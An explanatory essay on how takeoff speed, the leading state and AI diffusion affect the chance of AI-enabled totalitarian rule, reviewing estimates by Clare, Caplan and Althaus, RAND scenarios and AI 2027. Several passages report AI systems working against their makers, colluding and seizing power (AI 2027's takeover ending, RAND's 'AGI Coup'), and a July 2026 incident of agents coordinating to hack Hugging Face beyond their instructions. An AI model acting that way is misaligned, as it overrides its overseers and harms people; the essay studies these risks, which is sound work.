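# How the chance of an AI-enabled totalitarian outcome depends on takeoff speed, the leading country and adoption elsewhere

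## The outcome and the assumptions it depends on

Totalitarian regimes killed tens of millions of people in the twentieth century, and most of them lasted a few decades or less. The Nazis ruled Germany for twelve years and the Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for four. Some researchers who study the long-term effects of artificial intelligence think a future totalitarian regime could last far longer, because AI might do the work of the soldiers, police and officials whose loyalty rulers have never been able to take for granted. This is usually called stable totalitarianism. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, uses the term for a regime that stays in power for centuries or millennia.

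The chance of an AI-enabled totalitarian outcome depends heavily on how fast AI improves once it can do AI research, which state is ahead at that point, and how soon other countries have comparable systems. Any forecast relies on an assumption about each of these, even if the forecaster doesn't state it.

### Totalitarian and authoritarian rule

Most dictatorships are not totalitarian. The political scientist Juan Linz drew the standard distinction in 1964 while studying Franco's Spain, a stable dictatorship that fitted neither the democratic nor the totalitarian model. Linz and Stepan compare regimes on four dimensions in *Modern Nondemocratic Regimes*.

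| | Authoritarian regime | Totalitarian regime |
|---|---|---|
| Pluralism | Limited in politics; often a good deal of independent economic and social life | Almost none; the party has a monopoly of power and has destroyed nearly all earlier independent groups |
| Ideology | A characteristic mentality without an elaborate doctrine | An elaborate doctrine with a utopia as its goal |
| Mobilisation | Little, except at certain moments | Extensive, through compulsory organisations that the regime creates |
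| Leadership | A leader or small group, within limits that are vague on paper but fairly predictable | A leader without defined limits, unpredictable to elites and public alike |

A totalitarian regime is an autocracy that seeks complete control over its population's public and private life, not only a monopoly of political power. The definition does not require mass terror. Linz writes in *Further Reflections on Totalitarian and Authoritarian Regimes* that the limits on terror in Castro's Cuba helped persuade him that a regime could be totalitarian without killing on the Soviet scale. This matters for AI scenarios because a government with good enough surveillance might need very little visible violence.

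Few regimes come close to full totalitarianism. Linz and Stepan found that only nine of 125 countries that were not long-standing democracies had the worst possible score for political rights and civil liberties in every year from 1978 to 1987. They also added a category, post-totalitarian, for states such as Hungary in the 1980s, where the party's leading role still could not be challenged but an underground journal could print 20,000 copies an issue. A one-party state may therefore be totalitarian, post-totalitarian or authoritarian. If a state of one of the two milder kinds leads in AI, the scenario needs an extra step in which that state becomes totalitarian.

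The account fits AI scenarios badly on mobilisation. Hitler and Stalin relied on mass organisations and at least a show of enthusiasm, but a ruler with automated police and officials could control private life completely without either. Such a regime would fail Linz and Stepan's mobilisation test but still meet the one-sentence definition.

### Two different outcomes

In the global domination outcome, one totalitarian regime controls all or most of the world and nobody can remove it. For example, a totalitarian state might automate AI research two years before anyone else and use its systems to design weapons and cyberattacks that no rival can counter. It could then threaten the other great powers until they hand over their data centres, and stop anyone from building a system to match its own, possibly without ever fighting a war.

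In the domestic entrenchment outcome, a totalitarian regime becomes impossible to remove within its own borders, while other powers remain outside its control. Suppose a middle-sized dictatorship buys surveillance software abroad, copies a foreign AI model and builds a drone police force that uses both. Its citizens can no longer organise against it. Its neighbours have better AI, but its nuclear weapons deter them from invading.

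According to the 80,000 Hours guide, totalitarianism can ruin the whole human future only if a totalitarian regime emerges, dominates the world or a substantial part of it, and entrenches itself indefinitely. The domestic outcome does not require the second condition, which no state in history has come close to meeting. The regime also does not need to develop the technology first, because it can buy, copy, steal or reinvent what others have made. The guide suggests that control of one great power, with permanent rule at home and influence abroad, may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future.

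The same event can make one of the two outcomes more likely and the other less likely, so a single probability for "AI totalitarianism" would not show its effect on each. If capable AI spreads quickly to many countries, no single regime is likely to dominate the rest, but more regimes gain the means to make themselves permanent at home.

### What has ended such regimes

No totalitarian regime has yet held power unchanged for more than about a century. 80,000 Hours attributes this to outside competition, internal resistance and the problem of succession.

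Outside competition has mostly meant war. Foreign armies defeated Nazi Germany, Mussolini's Italy, imperial Japan and the Khmer Rouge, though of these only Nazi Germany and the Khmer Rouge were clearly totalitarian. Linz hesitated to call fascist Italy totalitarian because the monarchy, the army and the church all limited Mussolini's ambitions, and his discussion of wartime Japan points to authoritarian rule by soldiers and bureaucrats.

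Internal resistance comes from rival factions as well as from crowds. Even a dictator needs a coalition of supporters to run the state and put down revolts, and those supporters can abandon him.

Succession is a danger to a regime because it may soften or fall apart once the ruler who shaped it has gone. 80,000 Hours gives the example of the Soviet Union, which collapsed a few years after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. Linz's account makes that collapse hard to attribute to a single cause. He writes that social and economic change may have hastened it, but the leadership's decisions triggered it. Those leaders had long since stopped believing in the communist utopia, and resistance at the edges of the system succeeded because they had lost the will to put it down by force.

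AI might weaken each force in a different way:

- **Outside competition:** a state with far more advanced AI than its rivals could conquer them, or frighten them into obedience.
- **Internal resistance:** automated surveillance could find opponents before they organise, and an army of machines would not refuse to fire on them.
- **Succession:** a ruler could leave power to an AI system with fixed goals, and the regime could keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies of one loyal model, a possibility that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises.

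All of this is conjecture about future systems, and 80,000 Hours concedes that new technology could also help resistance movements to share information.

The forces also affect one another. The economist Bryan Caplan argued on Econlib (2005) that a totalitarian state that coexists with free ones must let its future leaders learn from abroad or fall dangerously behind, and that what they learn may destroy their faith in the system. World domination would end this dilemma, but a regime entrenched only at home would still face it unless it no longer relied on human heirs. An AI successor could in principle study foreign technology without its goals changing, assuming its makers know how to set an AI system's goals and keep them fixed.

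### Takeoff, lead, diffusion and adoption

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Here, a fast takeoff lasts months or less and a slow one lasts years or more. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, shows that other writers draw the lines elsewhere. The philosopher Nick Bostrom reserved "fast" for minutes to days and "slow" for decades to centuries. The AI researcher Paul Christiano called a takeoff slow if economic output doubles over four years before it first doubles over a single year. Even that would be extremely rapid growth by historical standards, so two people who both expect a slow takeoff may expect very different rates of change.

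The main reason to expect a fast takeoff is the possibility of an intelligence explosion, a self-reinforcing process in which AI systems speed up the development of better ones. Some people who expect AI to automate research think that shortages of hardware, data or theoretical insight would still hold progress back. They think it could take a decade or more to get from AI that fully automates research to AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field.

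A country's lead is how far it is ahead of the next country. Analysts can measure it in time, capability or deployed computing power, and these measures can give different results. For example, a country that released the best model six months before anyone else may have fewer chips to run it on than another country.

Diffusion is the spread of AI capability to other countries through copying, trade, theft, open release or independent invention. Adoption is the use of available AI in a country's economy, army and administration. Many writers use "diffusion" for both. When Sarma and colleagues ask how fast diffusion will go, they mean how soon an existing capability will transform the economy and society, which is mostly a question about adoption.

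A country with the best AI model can gain less from AI than a country that uses a weaker model more widely. Suppose two countries are the same size. The first has the world's best model, which raises output by 40% in any office that uses it, but only one office in ten does, so the gain across all its offices is 4%. The second has last year's model, which raises output by only 20%, but half of its offices use it, so its gain is 10%. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whose work Sarma and colleagues cite, argues that something similar decided earlier technological contests between great powers, in which the institutional capacity to spread a technology through the whole economy mattered more than pioneering it.

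How much adoption matters depends on takeoff speed. Ding's argument draws on technologies that took decades to spread, so it has less force if the decisive work happens inside a few laboratories. Sarma and colleagues describe a case in which capabilities advance quickly inside laboratories while the outside economy barely changes and outsiders can see little of the progress. A state that obtained a new class of weapon from such a laboratory would not need half its offices to use AI.

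Bostrom calls a lead a decisive strategic advantage when it is large enough to permit complete world domination. The standard is relative. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have allowed someone to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

Bostrom's standard is also much higher than military superiority, though people sometimes confuse the two. 80,000 Hours supports the idea with a remark by Mark Esper, a former US defence secretary, who reportedly said that the first nation to harness AI would have a decisive advantage on the battlefield for many years. That is a much weaker claim than Bostrom's. American precision weapons were overwhelming in the 1991 Gulf War, for example, but they did not give the United States control over the Soviet Union or China.

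### Plausible and probable

A scenario is plausible if nothing we know rules it out and each step could follow from the one before. A plausible scenario can still be unlikely, so it should not be read as a prediction. Planners have good reason to study plausible scenarios even when their probability is low or unknown. Sarma and colleagues compare forecasts of advanced AI with defence planning for a crisis over Taiwan, which governments should prepare for even if they think it unlikely.

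Adding detail to a scenario makes it more vivid but less probable. Suppose that the global domination outcome requires a fast takeoff, a totalitarian state in the lead when it begins, and no other country catching up before that state has used its advantage. If each condition independently has an even chance of being met, the chance of all three is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, or one in eight. If the scenario also names the state, and there is an even chance that the name is right, the probability drops to 0.0625. Many readers will still find the more detailed version more convincing, an error that psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

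Each number in the product has to be the probability of a step given that the earlier steps have happened. In a fast takeoff, rivals have less time to catch up, so someone who gives the third step a probability of 0.5 in general might give it 0.8 if the first two have happened, which makes the product 0.2. For the same reason, it makes no sense to vary one of the three assumptions while holding the others fixed.

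The opposite error is to consider only one route to the outcome. A totalitarian regime might also gain control of a strong international institution, or come to power in a democracy that already has the most advanced AI. Any such route that does not overlap with the first adds to the total probability. An analyst can also make almost any outcome look unlikely by splitting a single route into enough doubtful steps.

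Sensitivity is how much an estimated probability changes when one assumption changes. Multiplying three factors of 0.5 gives 0.125. Cutting one factor to 0.1 lowers the result to 0.025, while raising it to 0.9 increases the result to 0.225. Uncertainty about all three factors compounds, so if each could lie anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8, the product could be anywhere from 0.008 to 0.512, a 64-fold range.

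Published estimates can vary as widely. Caplan's probability for a lasting world totalitarian government, for example, ranges from 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall to 25% if only one is left. By contrast, an estimate of domestic entrenchment should depend little on which country leads, since a regime that can buy or copy its tools does not need to be ahead. It should depend much more on how easily those tools spread.

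## Published estimates and scenarios, and what they assume

Very few people have estimated the probability of lasting totalitarian rule. Stephen Clare, who wrote the 80,000 Hours guide to stable totalitarianism, knew of nobody who worked only on this problem. His own estimate multiplies a few numbers, and he says he is uncertain about every one. It is still a good place to start, because readers can connect each number to an assumption about AI and replace it with their own estimate.

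### Clare's calculation

Clare multiplies three probabilities to estimate the risk over roughly the next century.

| Step | Clare's probability | Assumptions that affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Future technology, particularly AI, makes entrenchment technically possible | 25% | Takeoff speed, but only slightly |
| A leader or group tries to use the technology to entrench their rule | 25% | Which states have the technology, and how many |
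| They gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and succeed | 5% | Takeoff speed, lead and diffusion together |

The product is 0.3125%, which Clare rounds to 0.3%, or about 1 in 330.

Takeoff speed has little effect on whether entrenchment becomes possible at all, because a century is long enough for even a slow takeoff. Someone who expects AI progress to stall for good would lower this number, and someone who expects machines to replace soldiers, police and officials within a few decades would raise it.

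The chance that somebody tries depends on which governments have the technology and how many do. A government that already claims authority over private life seems more likely to try than one that has to win elections. Suppose each government with the technology independently has a 5% chance of trying. The chance of at least one attempt is then 5% with one government, 26% with six and 64% with twenty. Clare's 25% could therefore mean one government with a 25% chance of trying or about six with a 5% chance each, and he doesn't choose between them.

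All three assumptions affect the 5% chance of success. Clare says he set it this low partly because he expects the rest of the world to resist. He also expects technical problems, opposition at home and social changes that no dictator could foresee. But other states can resist only if they have comparable systems or enough time to build them. Clare suggests counting a large part of NATO's military spending, almost $1.2 trillion in 2023, as effort against a totalitarian superpower. Governments could redirect much of that money to AI during a ten-year takeoff, but in a four-month takeoff they would have to resist mostly with the ships, aircraft and data centres they already had.

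If weaker resistance raised the chance of success from 5% to 20%, the total would rise to 1.25%. Even if success were certain, the total would be only 6.25%, the product of Clare's first two probabilities. A reader who thinks the risk is 10% must therefore disagree with him about how likely the technology is to arrive or how likely anyone is to try to use it.

The calculation also leaves out the loss of a single large country to totalitarianism, a route that Clare lists in the guide. The calculation's last step seems to require a decisive advantage over other states, but a government that entrenches itself only at home doesn't need one.

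Suppose the 5% is the product of a 20% chance of gaining the advantage and a 25% chance of then making the regime permanent. A regime that only wants to be permanent at home doesn't need the advantage, so the total becomes 25% × 25% × 25%, or about 1.6%, five times Clare's figure. The split is invented, and a regime with strong neighbours might have less than a 25% chance of lasting. Even so, Clare's 0.3% is better read as an estimate of global domination than of domestic entrenchment.

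### Althaus's objection and the figure of 1 in 30,000

David Althaus, who has written with Tobias Baumann about long-term risks from malevolent leaders, thinks Clare's earlier estimate of 1 in 30,000 is too low. Clare changed his numbers after Althaus read them, and the current guide's estimate is about 100 times higher. 80,000 Hours says in *Stable totalitarianism*, a repost of the guide, that it had already updated the text in response to feedback.

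The earlier version also had three steps:

| Step in the earlier version | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone invents an AI system that gives its controller a decisive edge | 10% |
| A totalitarian state invents it first, or the first state to invent it becomes totalitarian | 3% |
| That state manages to entrench its rule perpetually | 1% |

These multiply to 0.003%. In 80,000 Hours' *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024), Clare says the chance is "much less than 1%", which fits this version better but doesn't rule out 0.3%.

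The middle step contributes more to the hundredfold increase than any other step. It went from 3% to 25% because Clare changed the question from who would be first to whether anyone will try. As a result, the current calculation has no separate number for which state leads. In the old version, someone who became convinced that a totalitarian state was ahead could have raised the 3% to 30%, which would have raised the total tenfold. In the current version, the same person has to guess how much of the 5% reflects an assumption about the leader.

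Clare argues that a totalitarian superpower would be bad for every other country, so most countries have a strong incentive to prevent one. Althaus's main objection is that autocracies often help each other. He cites Germany, Italy and Japan in the 1940s, and the loose alignment today between Russia, China, Iran, North Korea and Venezuela.

This is a weak objection to Clare's estimate of world domination. Autocrats also lose their independence if somebody else conquers the world, and they have turned on each other before, as when Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union went to war less than two years after signing their 1939 pact. The present-day countries Althaus names have no common ideology, and some of them would be natural enemies if they didn't share an opposition to the West.

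His objection is much stronger for domestic entrenchment. An autocrat has no reason to stop a friendly neighbour from making its rule permanent at home, and may gladly sell it the tools. Democracies might disapprove but still decide that stopping it was not worth a war.

Althaus agrees that a totalitarian regime is very unlikely to control all or most of humanity's future. He thinks the chance that a totalitarian or fanatical regime controls a significant part of it is considerably higher, perhaps more than 1%. He notes that autocracies produce roughly 20–25% of world output, and that a naive extrapolation would give them the same share of the future. The extrapolation assumes that they don't reform and that their share of output stays the same. It also counts every autocracy, though few are totalitarian. Much of the gap between Clare's estimate and Althaus's exists because they are estimating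 different outcomes.

### Caplan's range

*The totalitarian threat* (Caplan, 2008), written long before current AI systems existed, gives a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. This estimate covers a different period from Clare's 0.3%. Spread evenly over ten centuries, Caplan's risk is about 0.5% per century, less than twice Clare's figure. But AI would make an even spread unlikely, since most of the risk might fall in the century when somebody first builds the technology.

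Caplan also said how his estimate would change under different conditions, which makes it unusually useful.

| Condition | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Cheap genetic screening for personality, with reproductive freedom | 3% |
| The same technology, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not decrease | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

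Caplan's estimates serve as a sensitivity analysis. They differ by a factor of about three between the two genetic screening cases, and by a factor of 250 between the two cases about the number of countries. Caplan puts so much weight on independent countries because he argues that free neighbours make succession dangerous for a totalitarian state.

The 5% must be an average of the conditional figures, weighted by how likely Caplan thinks each condition is. Suppose the number of countries either never falls or falls to one at some point in the next thousand years, and call the chance of a single world state *w*. Then 25*w* + 0.1(1 − *w*) = 5, so *w* is about 0.2, or 20%. Intermediate cases, such as a world of ten large blocs, make this calculation less exact. But if none of them is more dangerous than a single state, the chance that the number of countries falls at all must still be at least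 about 20%. Somebody who thinks that chance is only 2% but otherwise agrees with Caplan should arrive at a total of no more than about 0.6%.

The 250-fold range shouldn't be read as the effect of a policy that keeps countries independent, because part of it is a matter of logic. A world totalitarian government almost by definition reduces the number of independent countries to one, so the condition behind the 0.1% figure rules out most of the ways the outcome could happen. The 25% figure is more informative, because it implies that Caplan would give a single world state, however it came about, a 75% chance of avoiding lasting totalitarianism.

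The number of countries could also fall without conquest. Caplan warned on Econlib (2008) that turning to world government to deal with global catastrophes could lead to something worse. The same concern applies to proposals for a powerful international body to control AI. Such a body might make it harder for any one state to gain a decisive lead, while creating a central authority that a totalitarian movement could capture.

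Caplan's conditions concern genetics and borders, but his argument also applies to AI. In Econlib's *What the Future Holds*, he describes anything that helps to solve the problem of succession as the great technological danger. An AI successor with fixed goals would do that, so it would make the 0.1% estimate look too low. A technology's effect on the risk may also depend on who controls it. Caplan thinks that genetic screening lowers the risk if parents control it and doubles it if governments do.

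### What surveys have asked

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and published the results as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. They found that 73% of respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their population, and 86% did so for the spread of false information, for example through deepfakes.

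The 73% is the share of researchers who are worried, so it doesn't measure how likely they think the scenario is. A person can be extremely concerned about something with a 2% chance of happening. The question also covers any authoritarian government that uses AI for control, including one that falls ten years later, and respondents weren't asked whether AI helps authoritarian governments more than democratic ones. At most, the result supports the view that the tools for domestic entrenchment are plausible, and it isn't evidence about whether one regime could dominate the others.

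The researchers in the same survey also estimated a 50% chance that machines will be able to automate all human tasks by 2047, a result that matters more for Clare's calculation (cited in Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025, *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*). If that is right, Clare's 25% chance that entrenchment becomes technically possible within a century looks low. He could answer that a permanent regime needs AI systems that stay loyal indefinitely as well as automated labour.

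For a RAND report, Pavel and colleagues interviewed 26 prominent AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, some of them former policymakers. The interviewees regularly named the centralisation of AI development (how few actors can build the most advanced systems) as an important influence on who gains power. They generally disliked the idea that the United States would simply win or lose. They were not a random sample, and Pavel and colleagues warn that the report's scenarios may reflect the interviewees' focus on technical questions.

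### Four scenarios compared

Scenarios specify an order of events but not a probability. The most detailed is *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean (April 2025). A shorter RAND paper, *How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023), describes a "Chinese Surprise". Of the eight scenarios in the 2025 RAND report, "Authoritarian Advantage" and "The New '90s" are the most relevant to totalitarian outcomes. Its authors chose all eight for their potential impact and say that they are not predictions.

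| Scenario | Speed | Leader | AI in other countries | Who ends up with power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Fast, with superintelligence within a year of automated coding | A US company | China steals a leading model and stays a few months behind | AI systems in one ending, a small US committee in the other |
| Chinese Surprise | A sudden breakthrough, with no takeoff speed given | China | Other countries are caught off guard | Left open, though US leaders fear a Chinese military advantage |
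| Authoritarian Advantage | Rapid deployment, with no takeoff speed given | China, mainly in commercial and social use | China exports surveillance systems and shares computing power | China gains influence abroad, and autocrats gain control at home |
| The New '90s | AI rapidly accelerates research in important industries | The United States | Rivals are over a year behind in building AGI and years behind in using it | The United States |

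Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms humans in every field.

The RAND reports do not focus on takeoff speed. Pavel and colleagues sort their eight scenarios by how centralised AI development is and by which countries gain power. CFG, a European think tank, places each of the five scenarios in *The future of AI* on two axes, the speed of AI progress and the concentration of development. Separating the two makes it easier to imagine fast progress shared by many developers, or slow progress controlled by a few, although a very fast takeoff would tend to concentrate power.

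### *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, a fictional American company automates its own research and has superintelligent systems by the end of 2027. China steals one of its models early that year. By autumn, the leading Chinese project is only two months behind, and the Americans have found signs that their newest system is working against them. They have to decide whether to slow down.

In the first ending of *AI 2027*, the Americans continue, and the AI systems gain enough influence to take over. The American and Chinese systems make a deal and wipe out humanity. Pavel and colleagues cite this ending as a detailed example of how AI systems might collude. In the other ending, the Americans slow down, pool their computing power and build a system they can control. A small committee of officials and executives then has more power than any government in history, and the Chinese regime falls in a coup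 that AI helps to organise.

Neither ending is totalitarian. In the first, no human regime survives. In the second, a handful of people control AI that nobody else can match, which is most of what the global domination outcome requires. How they use it depends on their intentions and on whatever checks remain.

If China leads instead, the takeover ending hardly changes, since the AI systems betray their makers in either country. The slowdown ending changes a great deal because the committee would belong to a one-party state and could bring about global domination simply by deciding to use its power. This route requires the Chinese developers to work out how to control superintelligent AI, so a reader who thinks that is very hard should consider the route unlikely whichever country leads.

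If takeoff is slow instead, a two-month lead matters little, because several countries would have similar systems for years before any of them had superintelligence, and no committee could expect the others to give up. If the theft fails, the American lead is longer and the pressure to keep racing is weaker, which makes the slowdown ending more likely.

Kokotajlo's own median for AGI was 2028 when AI 2027 was published. By late 2025 he had moved it to around 2030, and he and his colleagues have kept updating their forecasts. A later date alone doesn't make a slow takeoff more likely, because an intelligence explosion could begin in 2032 and still last only months. But it does give other countries more time to gain or lose ground before the explosion begins, so it is less certain which country will lead.

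### The two scenarios in which China leads

In the Chinese Surprise scenario, foreign governments play down Chinese progress until Huawei, Baidu and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence jointly announce a breakthrough. Pavel and colleagues attribute the breakthrough to generous state funding, data from a huge population, and a policy of sharing resources between civilian and military organisations. The scenario ends when American leaders begin to worry about an asymmetric military advantage, far short of China gaining a decisive strategic advantage. To dominate the world, China would still have to turn the breakthrough into weapons, keep others from copying it and force the other nuclear powers to submit.

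The experts the RAND team consulted in 2023 mostly doubted that China would lead in capability. Their consensus was that China was highly unlikely to produce a major new advance, because the United States was better at encouraging private innovation. They thought China might still lead in adoption, because it could do better at putting existing technology to work in its offices and weapons.

The spread of AI would also make a Chinese advantage less likely to last. In the same paper, Pavel and colleagues predict that the ability to build powerful AI applications will spread widely, and argue that AI has no obvious chokepoints that governments could control. If so, other countries would soon reproduce the breakthrough. They might also steal it. The American think tank CNAS (2026) recommends that US policymakers prepare to steal or reverse-engineer AGI technology if China gets it first.

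Four of the same people worked on the 2025 report by Pavel and colleagues, which differs on both points. It treats export controls on chips as a way to influence how many countries can develop advanced AI, and its main China-led scenario no longer depends on a surprise breakthrough.

In Authoritarian Advantage, China succeeds because it uses AGI throughout its economy and society. It offers surveillance technology, infrastructure and computing power to governments in Latin America, Africa and the Middle East, where autocrats can identify dissidents with near-perfect accuracy. Meanwhile, the United States struggles with unemployment, disinformation and unrest, and its attempts to do without Chinese manufacturing slow its growth and annoy its allies.

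Pavel and colleagues label this outcome Chinese dominance, but the United States remains an independent power. The outcome is much closer to domestic entrenchment than to global domination, and it could entrench many regimes at once. Part of the scenario could therefore still happen if another country led in AI. If an American company builds AGI first and China copies it a year later, China can still sell surveillance systems to the same customers. The entrenchment abroad fails if those customers cannot get the technology from anyone or their police never learn to use it.

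The United States would decline much less if takeoff were slower. The scenario assumes that authoritarian governments cope better with sudden disruption because they can suppress its effects. Over twenty years, a democracy would have time to retrain workers and change its laws.

The scenario also relies on obedient AI. Dictators often get bad advice because their subordinates are afraid to tell them the truth, and Pavel and colleagues suggest that loyal and presumably truthful AGI could solve this problem. But AGI isn't guaranteed to be loyal or truthful. A dictator who hands the police and army to AI risks losing power to it, as every government does in another of their scenarios, "The AGI Coup", after developers hurriedly deploy systems that pursue their own goals.

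### The New '90s with a different leader

Among RAND's scenarios, The New '90s comes closest to showing how one state, in this case the United States, could dominate the world. In it, AI helps attackers more than defenders, for instance because it finds security flaws more easily than it fixes them. The US government therefore takes direct control of AI development. Export controls or tight security keep rivals more than a year behind in building AGI and years behind in using it. American AI then speeds up research in materials, biology and manufacturing, and the economic and military benefits compound.

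Pavel and colleagues compare the result to the position of the United States after the Cold War, which fell far short of ruling the world. But a totalitarian state with the same advantages might use them very differently. Putting such a state in the United States' place gives a plausible route to global domination, which none of the eight scenarios follows. The state would need a lot to get there. In this scenario, the United States can rely on its own resources for almost everything that AI requires, and nobody manages to copy its systems. A totalitarian state that depended on foreign chips, or whose models leaked, would not reach the same position.

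In "Cold War 2", AGI is so expensive that only large firms and states can build it. China and the United States both succeed, although each tries to deny the other the means to do so, and neither can dominate the other. AGI spreads through their armies and economies and changes both societies, and nothing in the scenario would prevent a government from using it to make its rule at home permanent. If AGI is cheap, the result is closer to "The Wild Frontier", in which states, companies and criminals all have it and no government can control its spread.

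Rivals might also act before the leader gets further ahead. In "Mushroom Cloud Computing", China comes to believe that it is falling permanently behind the United States and considers drastic action, perhaps against Taiwan. Pavel and colleagues compare its position to Japan's before Pearl Harbor, except that China has nuclear weapons and close economic ties to the rest of the world. If a totalitarian state were ahead, other countries would have at least as much reason to act early. Clare's 5% estimate depends partly on this kind of resistance, which could end in nuclear war.

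## How takeoff speed turns a lead in time into a lead in power

A four-month lead in AI gives a country a small advantage if AI improves slowly and a very large one if it improves fast. If capability doubles every *d* months, a lead of *L* months makes the leader 2^(L/d) times as capable as the follower.

| Lead | Capability doubles every 12 months | Every 4 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
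| 1 month | 1.06 times | 1.19 times | 2 times |
| 4 months | 1.26 times | 2 times | 16 times |
| 12 months | 2 times | 8 times | 4,096 times |

The advantage depends only on the lead, *L*, divided by the doubling time, *d*, so a one-month lead when capability doubles monthly gives the same advantage as a one-year lead when it doubles yearly. Four months is a realistic lead to use. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites a May 2026 estimate that openly released models trail the best closed ones by about that much.

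A ratio of 16 means different things depending on what is doubling. If it is software efficiency, the amount of work an AI system can do on a given set of chips, the leader can run 16 AI researchers on the chips the follower needs for one. A follower with four times as many chips would cut the leader's advantage to four AI researchers for each of its own.

The formula assumes a constant doubling time, but in an intelligence explosion each doubling would take less time than the one before. In the central calculation by Chan and co-authors, AI does all AI research, software quality first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the last. The ninth doubling takes about two weeks and ends about 17 months after the start.

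With a doubling time of two weeks, the formula would make a four-month lead worth a factor of 256. On these assumptions the actual factor is about 23, because the leader's doubling time was longer than two weeks for most of the previous four months. At the start of the process, the same lead was worth a factor of only 1.85.

The advantage might also be temporary. Chan and colleagues accept that progress must eventually hit physical and computational limits. If the leader reaches such a limit four months before its rival, it has about four months to use its superiority. A faster takeoff widens the gap in power but doesn't give the leader more time to exploit it.

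### From a lead in capability to world domination

Being 23 times as capable in AI is not the same as controlling the world. The argument that a fast takeoff leads to global domination needs four premises:

1. The leading state keeps its lead until its AI is far more capable than anyone else's.
2. It can turn that AI into usable force.
3. Other states cannot deter it, or sabotage its AI, in time.
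4. Its rulers choose to use the advantage to dominate everyone else.

The main threat to the lead is theft. A rival that copies the leader's model gains in a day what might otherwise have taken months. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, expects AI progress to speed up far more than spying does, because leaks will still come from people and their institutions. He notes that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. But that comparison is too favourable to the leader, because Soviet engineers had to build reactors and bomb factories, while somebody who steals a model needs only enough chips to run it.

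Turning AI into military force may be harder than keeping it secret. *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of the online essay series *Situational Awareness*, predicts that superintelligence would probably provide a decisive military advantage. The blogger thezvi lists some ways this might happen in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, including advanced drone swarms, new electromagnetic pulse weapons and decisive cyber weapons.

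However, a country that has designed a million drones still has to build them. Chan and colleagues warn that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because scientists still have to run experiments and manufacturers still have to find specialised materials. If takeoff lasts three months, the leader will end it with roughly the factories it had at the beginning. Cyberattacks are the most plausible exception, since they need little new hardware. Chan and colleagues think a state could turn a modest lead in cyber capabilities into a decisive one. Even so, it would have to be confident that no rival could still launch a missile from a submarine.

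Nuclear weapons are also the best reason to think rivals might be able to deter the leader in time, because they already exist and a threat to use them doesn't depend on having good AI. Rivals might also strike first. The "MAIM" in thezvi's title stands for mutual assured AI malfunction, the idea that states would deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any attempt.

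A fast takeoff makes this kind of resistance harder to organise. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes the Cuban missile crisis at ten times its real speed, lasting 31 hours and giving President Kennedy 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Rivals also have to notice the takeoff. In the mathematical model of *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), AI research can become self-amplifying before anyone sees it accelerate. Governments that know this might wait too long, or attack a project that was never going to lead to an intelligence explosion.

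Finally, the rulers have to want to dominate the world. The United States had the only nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to conquer the Soviet Union. Kokotajlo suggests that a human project with a decisive advantage might help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AI projects instead of taking over. A totalitarian government might have fewer scruples, but it would still risk losing power to its own AI. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents with instructions to work separately on a security test organised themselves over a makeshift message board and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

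A faster takeoff therefore gives thieves and foreign governments less time to act, but it also gives the leader less time to build anything. Global domination looks most plausible if software improves very fast and the leader can either win with software alone or keep its advantage long enough to manufacture weapons.

Domestic entrenchment depends on how much more power a ruler has than the people at home who might remove him. A fast takeoff would leave judges, generals and protesters less time to react. But a ruler who faces no serious resistance could reach the same position over twenty years by automating one department at a time, so takeoff speed should affect this outcome much less.

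### Whether a slow takeoff could produce the same advantage

The older view, which Kokotajlo associates with Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that one project goes through an intelligence explosion alone and gains a decisive strategic advantage. Christiano expected something more like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. People who cite him argue that many projects would then improve together, that the leader would be only slightly ahead, and that others would form coalitions against it.

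Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's view of takeoff speed and still put the chance that a single AI project would gain the ability to dominate the world at over 30%. He concluded from military history that a lead of 30 years would have been enough for world domination during the industrial era. Steamships with iron hulls had made the best warships of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he guessed that Germany in 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of defeating the whole world of 1910.

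If progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 3 to 0.3 years should be worth as much as a 30-year lead was before. He thought such leads were fairly normal in technology. The leading company could operate on money from investors or a government for about five years, use everything that others published and keep its own discoveries secret.

Kokotajlo also answered the coalition objection. He thought countries would find it harder to pool AI research than to organise a trade embargo, because progress depends on a few talented people talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition would be just another project that could gain a decisive advantage. This second point supports his claim that somebody might end up with overwhelming power, but not the claim that a totalitarian state could do so against a coalition of everyone else.

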